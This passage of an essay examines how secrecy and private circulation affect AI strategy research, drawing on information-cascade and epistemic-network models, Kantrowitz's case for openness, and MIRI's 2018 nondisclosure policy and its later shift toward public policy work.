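In September 2022 the Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI. Its staff published the probabilities a winning argument would have to change, including a 15% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI if human-level AI arrived. They acknowledged that they might be wrong to focus on AI, or might be working on the wrong parts of the problem. FTX collapsed in November, the staff resigned, and the fund never awarded the prizes or reported what it had learned.

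Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023, and its judges reported that the winning entries had not changed their views much. The contest asked for essays on the probability of human-level AI by 2043 and, if such AI arrived by 2070, on the probability of an existential catastrophe from losing control of it. One top prize went to an essay arguing that low interest rates showed investors did not expect transformative AI soon. Another went to an essay disputing an analogy between human evolution and AI systems that suddenly become dangerous.

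An answer to either question could have changed how much the funder spent on AI or which projects it chose. An extreme answer could have made the whole programme look pointless. But the contest, like the Future Fund's main prizes, tested the funder's estimates rather than whether its grants did more good than harm.

### Size errors and sign errors in the public record

| Work | Who raised the fault | Kind of fault | Time before they raised it | What changed |
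|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 model | titotal and Peter Johnson | Coding bugs and other size errors | 11 weeks for titotal | Median moved 27 months later |
| Cotra's draft | Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky and others | Disputed size | 6 months for Kokotajlo | Cotra moved her median about 10 years earlier |
| METR's time horizons | Apparently METR | Statistical size error | About a year | Recent 50% horizons fell by up to 20% |
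| Deworming estimate | GiveWell | Spreadsheet errors of size | 5 years | Estimated cost rose nearly a hundredfold |
| Grant to OpenAI | Hoffman, later Fowler | Possible sign error | Weeks for Hoffman | No known change to the grant |
| Human feedback | Other AI safety researchers | Possible sign error | About 5 years | Companies kept using the method |

Critics did best when they could check a calculation against something definite, such as what its author had meant to compute. Lifland had no reason to defend a formula he hadn't intended to write. Critics of the OpenAI grant had no formula to correct, and Open Philanthropy could accept every fact they mentioned and still believe that it had done more good than harm.

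The table contains no case in which public criticism clearly established a sign error and the people responsible then reversed it. That is disappointing for anyone who hopes publication will correct the most harmful mistakes. Timing may partly explain this, because critics of the grant and of human feedback were judging decisions that others had already made. A funder that published its reasoning before approving a grant would give critics a better chance of changing the decision, though it would also give opponents more warning.

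Public criticism can be useful even when it doesn't settle whether a decision did more good than harm. A funder considering a grant to another AI company can now read years of argument about AI races and board seats, rather than having to think of those problems itself.

The table is also a poor guide to how common errors are, because it contains well-known cases, and famous work attracts more critics than most strategy essays do. More seriously, errors in unpublished work don't enter the public record. Suppose there are 20 serious errors across 100 public analyses and another 20 across 100 private ones. If readers find 10 of the public errors and colleagues find 8 of the private ones, the public record will show 10 errors in public work and none in private work. Someone could wrongly conclude that private analyses are more accurate or that colleagues never catch anything.

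Selection probably also distorts the comparison between errors of size and errors of sign. A coding bug counts as an error once someone demonstrates it, but a possible sign error can remain a disagreement forever, even if the critics are right. The lack of proven sign errors in public work is therefore weak evidence that such errors are rare. A better estimate would require organisations to publish the mistakes they find in their private analyses, including those that made them cancel a plan. GiveWell already keeps a public list of its mistakes, and METR's regularization error is public only because METR announced it.

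## How conclusions spread when their arguments stay private

An analysis can influence people who never read it. Someone who has seen a restricted document may tell a friend that its author expects human-level AI within ten years, and the friend may change careers as a result. This is deference, or adopting a conclusion because of who holds it, without examining the argument.

Deference is often sensible. Patients who defer to doctors, for example, can usually find out how other patients fared. But people who defer to an unpublished argument about AI policy seldom have a track record to consult. If the argument contains a mistake, neither they nor the people they tell can find it.

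### Trust in unseen documents

Cremer complained about secret Google documents as part of a broader argument against value alignment among effective altruists, by which she meant agreement on the movement's basic values, methods and priorities. People who agree with each other work together quickly, so organisations prefer to hire and fund them. Cremer thought this preference made the movement more uniform over time and weakened the criticism it needed to notice its mistakes.

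According to Cremer, members of the movement regarded a few leaders as exceptionally intelligent and thought it humble to move their own views towards theirs. This trust also let leaders keep information secret on the grounds that it was hazardous. Members who questioned a leader's decision risked seeming not to have understood it. Cremer thought the movement welcomed small disagreements, which reassured everyone that criticism was working, but made it hard to challenge central beliefs. She also objected that members raised their estimates of how likely extreme events were just because other members had predicted them.

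Most of Cremer's evidence was her own experience between 2015 and 2020, and she didn't know how typical it was. Other effective altruists had told her they shared her worries but feared losing respect or funding if they spoke out. She also cited surveys in which 64% to 81% of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences, compared with 23% of philosophers. The surveys show unusual agreement about ethics, but they don't measure how much members defer to one another about AI.

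The two commenters who disagreed about how far people trusted these documents came to agree in part. The sceptic had heard people say that an argument might be in a secret document somewhere, but didn't think they really trusted the process. The other thought comments suggesting such trust had perhaps become less frequent. The sceptic then agreed that people gave MIRI's conclusions a lot of weight because they assumed its internal reasoning was good, and thought this was bad, but had seen nothing similar with OpenAI. Neither had counted anything, so the exchange is decent evidence that such trust existed but not that it was widespread.

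The less sceptical commenter also gave a bit more weight to a person's view on when advanced AI would arrive after hearing that the person had written a 200-page document about it. This is reasonable up to a point. If 30% of people with roughly correct views write something that long, and 20% of people with mistaken views do, the document's existence favours the view by 3 to 2. Somebody who thought the view was 50% likely to be roughly correct should move to 60%. Reading the document could move them much further in either direction. For example, they might find that all 200 pages depend on one weak assumption.

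The same commenter thought that outsiders with no personal reason to trust the authors would give unseen documents less weight, and would largely be right to do so. The main harm of secrecy might then be that the movement couldn't convince sceptics, though they would at least keep an independent opinion.

### Counting one argument several times

Suppose three advisers tell a funder that a proposed policy would do good. Each adviser would say this 70% of the time if the policy really would do good, and 30% of the time if it would do harm. One such judgment therefore has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3, meaning that the funder should multiply the odds that the policy is good by 7/3. If the advisers worked independently, their combined ratio is

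(7/3)³ = 343/27 ≈ 12.7.

A funder who began with even odds should now be about 93% confident if the three advisers judged independently. But if all three are repeating the same memo, the funder has only one judgment to go on, so the likelihood ratio is still 7/3 and the funder should be only 70% confident.

Double counting can make a policy look beneficial when its expected value is negative. If the policy would do either 10 units of good or 30 units of harm, its expected value is about +7 at 93% confidence that it would do good, and −2 at 70%. The funder would support a policy that the evidence doesn't justify, even though none of the advisers said anything untrue.

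Private circulation makes double counting easy because a private memo is hard to trace. When three published reports cite the same study, a reader can see that they share a source. Three people who got their view from the same memo may each say "I think the policy would help" without mentioning it, perhaps because they promised not to. They could prevent much of the double counting by saying whether they had worked the question out themselves, checked somebody else's argument or just believed it. Someone who has checked the memo carefully adds some evidence, though less than someone who reached the same view without it.

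### Information cascades

A group can reach the wrong conclusion even when everyone in it reasons perfectly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how this can happen when people see what others decided but not why. They can end up in an information cascade, where each person does best to copy earlier decisions whatever their own information suggests.

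Imagine that three funders, Ann, Bob and Carol, decide in turn whether to support a new kind of AI policy work. The work is equally likely to do good or harm. Each funder studies it privately and reaches the correct view with probability p = 0.7.

Ann has only her own view, so she follows it. Suppose she makes a grant. Bob can infer that she thought the work was good. If he agrees, he makes a grant too. If he disagrees, their views cancel out, and he tosses a coin.

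Suppose Bob also makes a grant. His decision is weaker evidence than Ann's, because it may have come from the coin. He would make the grant with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85 if the work does good, and 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65 if it does harm. Together, the two grants give odds of

(7/3) × (0.85/0.65) ≈ 3.05

in favour of the work. If Carol's own study suggests that the work is harmful, she multiplies these odds by 3/7 and gets about 1.3. The odds still favour the work, so she makes a grant despite her doubts.

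Carol would have made the same grant if her study had been encouraging, so the next funder learns nothing from it. That funder is in Carol's position and also copies, as does every later funder. After ten grants, the odds in favour are still about 3 to 1. Someone who mistook the grants for ten independent judgments would calculate the odds as (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1.

If Ann and Bob make opposite decisions, these cancel out and Carol starts afresh. This happens with probability p(1 − p) = 0.21, so a cascade has almost certainly begun by the tenth funder. When the work is good, the chance that funders eventually settle on supporting it is

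p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)] ≈ 0.75.

Funders who see only one another's decisions end up wrong about 25% of the time, which is hardly better than the 30% for a single funder working alone. If eleven funders could read one another's analyses and follow the majority view, they would be wrong only about 8% of the time. The review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that when people can see one another's private information as well as their actions, evidence keeps accumulating and the group eventually settles on the right choice.

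Rejections can cascade too. The 1992 paper gives the example of a journal referee who learns that two other journals have turned an article down. Similarly, a researcher may struggle to get a grant from a third funder after two have refused, particularly if those two never explained why. The 2021 review cites evidence that patients waiting for transplants refused good kidneys because people ahead of them in the queue had refused them.

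Cascades are also fragile because they rest on so little evidence. Suppose a critic publishes a finding against the policy work that is as strong as one funder's private view. The public odds fall from about 3 to about 1.3. The next funder with private doubts will then refuse, and each decision again reveals something about what the funder thinks. A published argument can be useful without settling the question, because it may be enough to make people act on what they already know.

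In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) reviews laboratory tests of the model. As predicted, groups generally fail to use all the information their members have. Some participants follow their own evidence when, according to the theory, they should copy others, and this helps the people after them. But participants also tend to treat late decisions in a cascade as informative when they aren't, which makes the problem worse.

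Real funders can call one another and ask for reasons, and some know much more than others. In theory, a group will eventually reach the right answer if its members occasionally have evidence strong enough to outweigh everything they have seen others do. Cascades are therefore most likely when decisions are widely known, nobody has decisive evidence, and the reasons stay in internal memos.

### Whether researchers can share too much

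Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) found that sharing evidence, not just decisions, can harm a group. In his example, four medical researchers put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two optimists test the new treatment, while the others keep working on the old one, which gives them no evidence about the new one. The new treatment is better, but by chance both tests come out slightly against it.

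If all four researchers see both results, their estimates fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody thinks the new treatment is worth testing, so they abandon it for good. But if the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would still have been about 0.56, so she would have run another test and might have discovered the mistake.

Zollman then simulated groups of various sizes. In some, researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results, while in others everyone saw everyone's results. The rings settled on the better treatment more often but took much longer. Adding one person to the ring who was connected to everybody gave results in between. Among the networks of six researchers, reliability was predicted by the number of connections but not by how unequally they were shared.

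The ring's advantage disappears under many conditions. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had given the two options success rates of 50% and 50.1%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, raising the better rate to 51% cut the ring's advantage to less than two percentage points, and raising it to 52.5% eliminated the advantage. Larger groups gained little from the ring even at Zollman's original rates. A hundred researchers who saw everyone's results were right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while a ring of a hundred was always right but took 1,977.

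Rosenstock and colleagues conclude from simulations that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data and options that are difficult to tell apart. AI strategy research seems to fit that description. But the simulated researchers get new results every round, whereas someone who recommends slowing AI development can't test that repeatedly and count the successes. It is therefore unclear whether the model applies to strategy research.

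Even when the problem is hard, Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies than withholding data. Some researchers can continue to explore the less popular option, and the group can demand more evidence before it settles the question. A funder could similarly pay someone to develop the case against its current plan while letting everybody read the arguments on both sides.

### Private groups as networks

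In Zollman's ring, neighbours show each other their full results. A private arrangement would resemble it if several small teams studied the same question, exchanged complete analyses with one or two other teams, and did not hear what everyone else had concluded. The semi-independent teams that a commenter proposed in 2019 come fairly close. Such teams could keep an unpopular idea under study long enough to test it properly.

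In much private circulation, the evidence stays within a small circle while the conclusion spreads through grants, job offers and conversation. People outside the circle then abandon their own ideas without gaining any evidence, as the later funders do in a cascade. Zollman's result does not support this arrangement, because the ring is reliable only if bad news and popular opinion spread slowly.

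When many people defer to one well-known source, the network looks more like a star, with that source at the centre. Suppose ten people repeatedly average their own estimate with those of everyone they are connected to. If one person is connected to the other nine, and those nine have no other connections, the central person has about 36% of the influence on the group's final estimate and each of the others has about 7%. If the central person initially puts the risk of some policy at 60% and everyone else puts it at 10%, the group settles on about 28%, although the average of the original estimates was 15%.

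In experiments that Zollman reviews, groups' estimates leaned towards the initial guesses of the best-connected people. This improves accuracy if those people are also the most reliable, which is the best argument for deferring to whoever has thought longest about AI. But the group needs some way to tell who is reliable, and that is difficult when the best-connected people don't show their reasoning.

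When thirty people from all the main organisations comment on a restricted document, they see the same evidence and one another's reactions, so they may agree too quickly, and people elsewhere may then defer to them as a group. An author can reduce both risks by collecting comments separately before showing them to everyone, and by asking readers not to pass on the conclusion without the reasons.

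### The 2019 debate on AI timelines

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, started an online debate about AI timelines, forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. She described an organisation that expected such AI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, because sharing them might help someone build it sooner. A colleague of hers had called this a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it.

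Taylor didn't think most people were consciously lying. She argued that optimistic projects attract more money, so people have an incentive to believe that AI is near. Fear of a rival can also attract money. Japan's Fifth Generation project, an attempt to build intelligent computers in the 1980s, alarmed the United States into funding its own research. The Japanese project missed many of its goals, and some American computer scientists later said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to win government support.

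One critic replied that many people who expected AI soon worked at nonprofits or universities, and that it was unfair to call unconscious bias a scam. AI has advanced very quickly since 2019, which makes short timelines look more reasonable than Taylor suggested. That doesn't show that the organisation's secret reasons were sound, because its forecast could be right even if they weren't.

A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, defended some secrecy. If a researcher expects AI soon because two technologies would work well together, saying so publicly could prompt someone to combine them. The employee admitted that secrecy might also keep the researcher from learning that others had already tried the combination and found that it didn't work. Private discussion could reveal this too, and the employee wasn't sure that public discussion would do much better. That depends on whether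 the private discussion includes anyone who has tried the combination.

Another participant was sceptical of any reasoning that people hadn't written down and exposed to public scrutiny. If private forecasts were wrong, safety researchers would choose less relevant projects. Someone who wrongly expects human-level AI in five years might abandon a promising ten-year project. Such mistakes are likely because predicting the future is hard, and the participant saw no compelling reason to think safety researchers were better at it than other thoughtful AI researchers.

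The participant also complained that effort was wasted because everyone had to rediscover the arguments, work out why others held their views, and decide whom to trust. If 50 researchers each spent two weeks on this, it would take about two years of work in total. Some of the repetition is valuable, since people who reach the same answer separately provide independent evidence. But researchers who already know what a respected organisation believes may stop looking for mistakes once their answer matches it.

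As a compromise, the participant suggested publishing a forecast with a rough statement of how much of it depended on secret technical arguments, so that listeners would at least know how much they were taking on trust. The forecaster could then publish the other arguments, such as those based on how long similar technologies had taken.

Taylor proposed that someone with a dangerous argument could show it to a person both they and their doubters trusted. Another commenter worried that people would penalise an honest researcher who couldn't explain the secrecy without revealing the secret. Taylor's proposal partly answers this, but the trusted person would need to check whether the argument was correct as well as whether it was dangerous. Otherwise, the doubters might hear that the argument was dangerous and conclude that its forecast was right.

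People may also imagine good reasons where none exist. The MIRI employee gave the example of the American Space Shuttle, which was officially supposed to save money, a justification that didn't make sense. According to the employee, Soviet planners assumed that the Americans were rational and must have a secret use for it, so they built a copy to be ready when the secret came out. The employee's point was that people can infer hidden facts from a strategy, because the Soviets might have worked out the secret use if there had been one. But there was none, and the Soviets copied an expensive decision because they trusted reasoning they couldn't see.

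### Changes of mind that nobody explains

Deference causes further trouble when the people who started an idea abandon it. Wei Dai later argued that early AI safety thinkers had paid too little attention to the possibility that AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the right goals, couldn't be solved in time without a long pause in AI development. Some had since changed their minds about a pause but hadn't publicly acknowledged their original mistake, and Dai thought this made them partly responsible if others repeated it.

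Dai was worried about a new movement to address other risks from AI, including the mistreatment of AI systems, extreme concentration of power and AI-powered manipulation. He thought at least one of these problems would probably take decades to solve. If the movement's founders didn't say so early, they might attract people whose jobs and status depended on having a solution, who would then find it hard to support a pause.

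He also thought that some of Yudkowsky's early ideas were still harming the field, including the plan to build a friendly AI before somebody else built an unfriendly one. Dai said Yudkowsky was now trying hard to change this, but another commenter suspected that some leaders of AI companies still believed in the plan and that it was fuelling the race. Dai partly blamed himself. He had argued against the plan from the beginning, but perhaps not hard enough, because he had benefited from the field's interest in his work on decision theory.

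Some participants disagreed that the early thinkers had made a mistake. One still thought that people should try to build friendly AI first while also trying to ban unfriendly AI. Another had believed since the early 1990s that a long enough pause was politically impossible, and thought many others had too. If so, the early thinkers may have considered a pause and rejected it. A public explanation from those who changed their minds would help settle this by showing whether they had become more pessimistic about alignment or more optimistic about politics.

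Corrections tend to reach fewer people than the original claim even when everything is public. Zollman describes a model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor in which only people who have already accepted a false idea take up and pass on its correction, so the correction spreads less widely. Private circulation makes it even harder for a correction to reach people. Suppose someone writes a memo and tells five people its conclusion, and each of them tells four more. If the writer later finds a mistake and informs the original five, but each of them remembers to tell only two of their four contacts, ten of the 25 people will still believe the conclusion. The writer can't warn those ten directly without knowing who they are, and they can't look up the memo because it isn't public.

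## Whether closed groups correct their own mistakes

Private circulation does little harm if the group that makes a mistake also finds it in time. Colleagues have some advantages in correcting mistakes, since they know the work well and can change course without public embarrassment. The best-known argument that they will often fail anyway comes from an essay about military secrecy. MIRI is a partial test case, because it stopped publishing most of its research in 2018 and gave up on its main project two years later.

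### Ordinary and cherished errors

In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), Dartmouth engineering professor Arthur Kantrowitz argued that a democracy gains more strength from openness than its adversaries gain from reading what it publishes. He was writing about military technology during a long peacetime rivalry.

Kantrowitz adopted the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances by trial and the elimination of error. Secrecy makes trial harder because a really new idea seldom wins support inside a hierarchy. Its inventor usually has to convince people outside first, which is hard if the project is secret.

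Secrecy also makes some errors harder to eliminate than others. Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from cherished errors, which powerful people want to keep for the sake of their prestige, politics or money. Removing a cherished error therefore requires a fight. In open science that fight takes place in journals and public meetings, but in a secret project it almost always becomes a political battle, and the stronger side wins, even though everyone keeps using scientific language.

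Suppose a foundation has made large grants to an AI company because its director believed in them. The director will probably thank an analyst for finding that the budget counts some salaries twice, but may not thank her for finding that the grants have sped up an AI race. If the foundation had published its reasoning, she could look for support among outside experts. Because it hasn't, she has to persuade the director or the director's allies, who may also decide whether to promote her.

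A cherished error is one that somebody in the group notices but loses the argument over, whereas nobody in the group notices a shared blind spot. Showing the analysis to more colleagues won't help much with a cherished error if they all answer to the same director. Sign errors are probably more likely than size errors to become cherished, because admitting one means admitting that the organisation did harm. But people may readily correct a sign error in an intern's draft, and a director may cling to a size error such as an inflated forecast.

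Kantrowitz's main example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. The project's leaders had reasons to prefer one answer whatever the evidence, because a technical choice might determine whether money went to Ohio or Texas, and revealing a weakness might reduce the project's budget. The plan would fail if the Soviet Union could build decoys that the defence couldn't tell from warheads. But the government classified research on such countermeasures, and the public debate became a contest between authorities who each cited secrets.

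His remedy was to fund separate, unclassified research on the underlying science. This research would give the public enough knowledge to judge the plan without revealing the design of any actual decoy. Similarly, a foundation could publish its general analysis of how grants affect AI races without naming the company it was negotiating with.

Kantrowitz also proposed a Science Court, which could work even inside a closed group. Experts on each side of a technical dispute would argue before scientists with no stake in it. *Arthur Kantrowitz, 1913-2008, Foresight Advisor*, the Foresight Institute's obituary, recalls the proposal, which Drexler developed into "fact forums" in an early book. A foundation could let its analyst and its director argue a disagreement before someone who worked for neither, without publishing anything.

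Kantrowitz admitted that researchers like him start with a strong bias towards openness, because publishing advances their careers. He also limited his argument to technology. He called secrets that spare officials from explaining their policies "disastrously divisive", but did not discuss them further. Much private AI strategy work is more like those secrets than like a weapon design, so applying his argument to it is an extension, though a reasonable one, because foundations also have directors and budgets. He also thought openness mattered most when a project needed a lot of new knowledge, as AI strategy does.

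### Whether the damage grows with time

Kantrowitz thought secrecy does more damage the longer it lasts. In 1982, Reagan signed an order forbidding officials from classifying information to hide crimes, inefficiency or embarrassment. Kantrowitz read this list of forbidden motives as a guide to how people abuse secrecy. When employees see a colleague hide a failure and get away with it, some of them copy him. As more people do it, the ban becomes harder to enforce, and the habit spreads faster.

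Because this takes time, a new organisation can be both secretive and effective for a while. Kantrowitz used this to explain the success of the scientific organisations that the United States created at the start of the Second World War, whose recruits may not have tolerated such abuses. He was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the country had entered the war with an old, well-developed secrecy system, but he did not compare old and new organisations to support this.

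It matters a great deal whether the cost of secrecy is fixed or growing. Suppose secrecy brings an organisation 10 units of benefit a year and costs it 4 units in lost criticism. If the cost stays at 4, the organisation gains 6 units every year and can reasonably stay secretive for good. If the cost also rises steadily by 1 unit a year, the yearly gain after t years is 6 − t, and the total gain so far is

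6t − t²/2.

After six years, secrecy does more harm than good each year, but its cumulative net benefit doesn't fall to zero until year twelve. In year ten, the managers could truthfully say that secrecy had done more good than harm overall, although they should have ended it four years earlier.

Will Bradshaw, who reviewed the essay online in 2020, suspected that real organisations make this mistake because the benefits of secrecy come quickly and are easy to see, while the decline is gradual and hard to notice from inside. An agency may also become famous for old successes while its recent failures are still secret. Bradshaw called this speculation and was unsure whether Kantrowitz was right. The essay gives few concrete examples and cites even fewer sources. He said he was wary of any persuasive argument without evidence, especially one that suited his own preference for openness.

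He also raised private companies as a counterexample, since they usually develop products in secret and many do it well. Perhaps they suffer from secrecy as much as governments do and would make faster progress in the open, or perhaps something protects them from its harms.

Kantrowitz doubts operations that face neither public scrutiny nor "free marketplace control", which suggests that a market can correct some mistakes the public can't see. A company can hide a bad design from its rivals, but it will find out the design is bad when customers don't buy the product. A foundation has no customers who would leave if its theory of AI races were wrong. Even an AI company gets this kind of correction only for its products, since people can be happy with a chatbot whose maker is wrong about how to make advanced AI go well.

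Gregory Lewis, who works on biological risks, replied that listing considerations for and against secrecy doesn't show what balance to strike. Likewise, knowing that locking up psychiatric patients for their own good might go terribly wrong doesn't settle when doctors should do it. Lewis accepted that secret organisations are likely to reason worse and be more prone to corruption, other things being equal, but he doubted that these problems keep getting worse. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, has worked in secret for decades, as have many defence contractors, and they didn't look dramatically worse to Lewis in the 1980s than in the 1950s.

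He conceded that this was weak evidence, because growing budgets could have hidden a decline, but he thought that anyone claiming a decline had to show it. Bradshaw agreed that the main uncertainty was probably whether secrecy causes steady decay or a fixed disadvantage. He thought the way to refute Kantrowitz was to find big successes by institutions that had long been secret.

According to Lewis, the NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, years before academics published it. An IBM cryptographer later disclosed that his team had known the technique by 1974 and had kept it secret after consulting the NSA, which was then more than 20 years old.

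This also weakens an argument that Kantrowitz drew from cryptography. Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, had objected to open research by a handful of mathematicians, partly because it might show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz inferred that the best secret programmes abroad must be missing things that a small open one would find, and asked why American programmes should be any different. But Inman may have thought his own agency was better than the foreign ones. Still, one success doesn't rule out a gradual decline, and outsiders can't count the discoveries a secret agency failed to make.

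The American senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote a book against government secrecy. *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes his conclusion that secrecy "prevented American government from accurately assessing the enemy". One of his examples is the CIA's apparent failure to forecast the collapse of the Soviet Union. Assessing a rival is much closer to AI strategy research than building a weapon is. But many academics who worked from public sources didn't foresee the collapse either, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation.

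There is therefore a fairly strong case that secrecy does some lasting harm, but only a weak case that corruption makes that harm grow. In AI strategy, the harm could grow even if everyone stayed honest because, as Karnofsky worries, the next generation of critics might not emerge.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing

In November 2018, MIRI announced a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, under which most of its results would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* that the step was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences.

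The research concerned how to build AI rather than what governments or funders should do about it. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a computer adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps to reduce its errors. MIRI thought systems built this way would be too opaque to control, and looked for different foundations that people could understand from the start. Its researchers wrote software to test their ideas.

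Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, gave the reasons for the policy in *2018 Update* (2018), which he wrote with other staff. One was that safety research might help people build more powerful AI. Some discoveries wouldn't do this, just as interval arithmetic tracks the rounding error in a calculation but doesn't speed it up. Others might resemble probability theory, which can't identify a cat in a photograph but was central to inventing programs that can. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI would find, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

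Worry about this had also affected how people thought. Researchers reported that they held back from ideas whose dangers they hadn't had time to consider. They said they thought more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and wait to assess its dangers until they wanted to share it more widely.

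MIRI's other reasons for keeping its research private had nothing to do with danger. It was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas took time. Soares compared its work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with his intuitions about electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. Most scientists could reasonably wait for the equations. Soares also kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood why it had written them, which suggested to him that these readers weren't getting much out of the papers.

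Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and raise money, would help other researchers less, and would face the social and practical burdens of secrecy. It would also get less useful feedback from visitors and from scientists elsewhere. MIRI planned to work hard on recruitment, and Soares wasn't very worried about helping others less, but he expected the other drawbacks, including the lost feedback, to remain more or less in full.

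That loss was more serious because the research was hard to test. Soares wrote that people had to judge its progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. MIRI would have no customers and few outside critics for this work, so it would depend heavily on its own researchers to notice if the work was going badly.

### How the research ended

MIRI noticed problems with its own research. In December 2019, it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, MIRI (2020) published a statement by Soares that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. They thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others began different experiments.

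This counts against a strong version of Kantrowitz's argument. The research had grown out of ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein, so any mistake in it was made by powerful people. They still stopped it within about three years and said so publicly. But they stopped it because they had changed their own minds, so nobody had to overcome their opposition. Outsiders can't tell what would have happened if a junior researcher had reached the same conclusion in 2018 and Soares and Yudkowsky had disagreed.

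MIRI gave part of the credit to closer contact among its staff. During the pandemic, many researchers moved to quieter areas to live and work together. They found that they got feedback on ideas sooner, ran more experiments that could settle a disagreement, and changed direction more often. MIRI described the move away from the 2017 research as the biggest such change. This is MIRI's own account, but it suggests that a small group can sometimes correct itself faster by working more closely together.

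The case doesn't show whether outside scrutiny would have ended the research sooner. If MIRI's staff had a 40% chance each year of realising that they should stop, they would have taken two and a half years on average. If outside critics had raised the chance to 50%, the average would have been two years, saving MIRI six months of work. One project is far too little evidence to estimate the staff's own chance, and nobody could observe how much critics would have raised it.

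To judge whether a closed group corrects its own mistakes, outsiders would need to see the withheld work and know when the serious problems first appeared. Even Soares didn't know why the project had failed. He thought the cause might be poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. An outside expert might have spotted a flaw in the theory early, but could have done little about poor execution.

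A project's failure doesn't prove that starting it was a mistake. A project with a 10% chance of making AI safe could be well worth trying, even though it would probably fail. But when MIRI keeps a failed project private, other researchers can't learn which approaches it tried and may repeat them.

The predicted difficulty of raising money for private research apparently did MIRI little harm in 2020. MIRI listed about $6.4 million in support that year, of which $4.38 million came from Open Philanthropy. With so much money from one funder, MIRI could continue without convincing many donors who could judge it only by its public work. That helped the staff concentrate, but it also removed a check, since donors who lose confidence in a project can stop funding it.

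### What former staff and others reported

People have disagreed about what MIRI's secrecy was like from the inside. In an online discussion, a former researcher accepted that some secrecy between colleagues could be reasonable, but objected to a rule that researchers shouldn't ask one another what they were working on. The rule hid only who was working on a secret project, and knowing that would hardly help anyone build AI. MIRI could have protected its ideas just as well by letting people say they had a secret project without saying which. Because the rule served its official purpose so poorly, the former researcher suspected it had another, such as controlling people by isolating them.

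One person replied that many researchers seemed to prefer saying nothing because it was easier than working out what they were allowed to say. The former researcher answered that the rule was compulsory. That addresses whether researchers chose to be silent, but it doesn't explain why MIRI made the rule. Managers often make rules stricter than necessary because simple rules are easier to follow.

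The rule also fits poorly with Soares's account, in which the policy made it easier to share ideas with colleagues. The two accounts may describe different periods or different projects. If researchers couldn't ask about one another's work, MIRI lost some internal criticism as well. Ten readers who each have a 25% chance of noticing a mistake will find it 94% of the time, but if only three of them know about the project, that falls to 58%.

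A researcher whose work MIRI funded had a milder view. The policy didn't directly affect this person, who published nearly everything except early ideas. They thought it was fair to judge an organisation only by what it published, but wrong to dismiss it just for also keeping some work private. That rule is sensible for a donor choosing between organisations, but it doesn't help an organisation find mistakes in its private work.

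### What carries over to strategy

Strategy researchers share some of MIRI's reasons for privacy, namely half-formed ideas, little time and readers who misunderstand them. The danger of helping someone build more powerful AI is a weaker reason in their case. They are also less able to correct themselves than MIRI's researchers, who could test some of their ideas by writing programs. The fact that one closed group abandoned a technical project is therefore only weak evidence that another would abandon a harmful strategy.

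MIRI's next big change was in its strategy, and its staff learned something important to that change by going public. In January 2024, its chief executive announced that MIRI had put policy and communication ahead of research during 2023. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. MIRI had previously put much more hope in a technical solution, because the obstacles to such an agreement were so obvious.

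MIRI made the change partly because it had lost even more hope in technical work, and partly because the public and policymakers had taken its warnings better than it expected. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for a worldwide moratorium on training large new AI systems. His article was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and many readers who weren't specialists responded sensibly. MIRI's staff could have debated in private for years how people would react and learned less than they did from publishing the article. Their earlier pessimism about the public may still have been justified before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which made many more people willing to listen.

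The announcement also included a dissent from someone at MIRI who thought research was its real strength and wanted it to remain a major focus. Readers could weigh that objection against the new plan, but they can't tell whether anyone had argued for ending the earlier project sooner.

MIRI has since published its central argument where anyone can criticize it. In 2025 it released *The Problem*, a free introduction to the threat of extinction from AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

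### The argument over MIRI's founding plan

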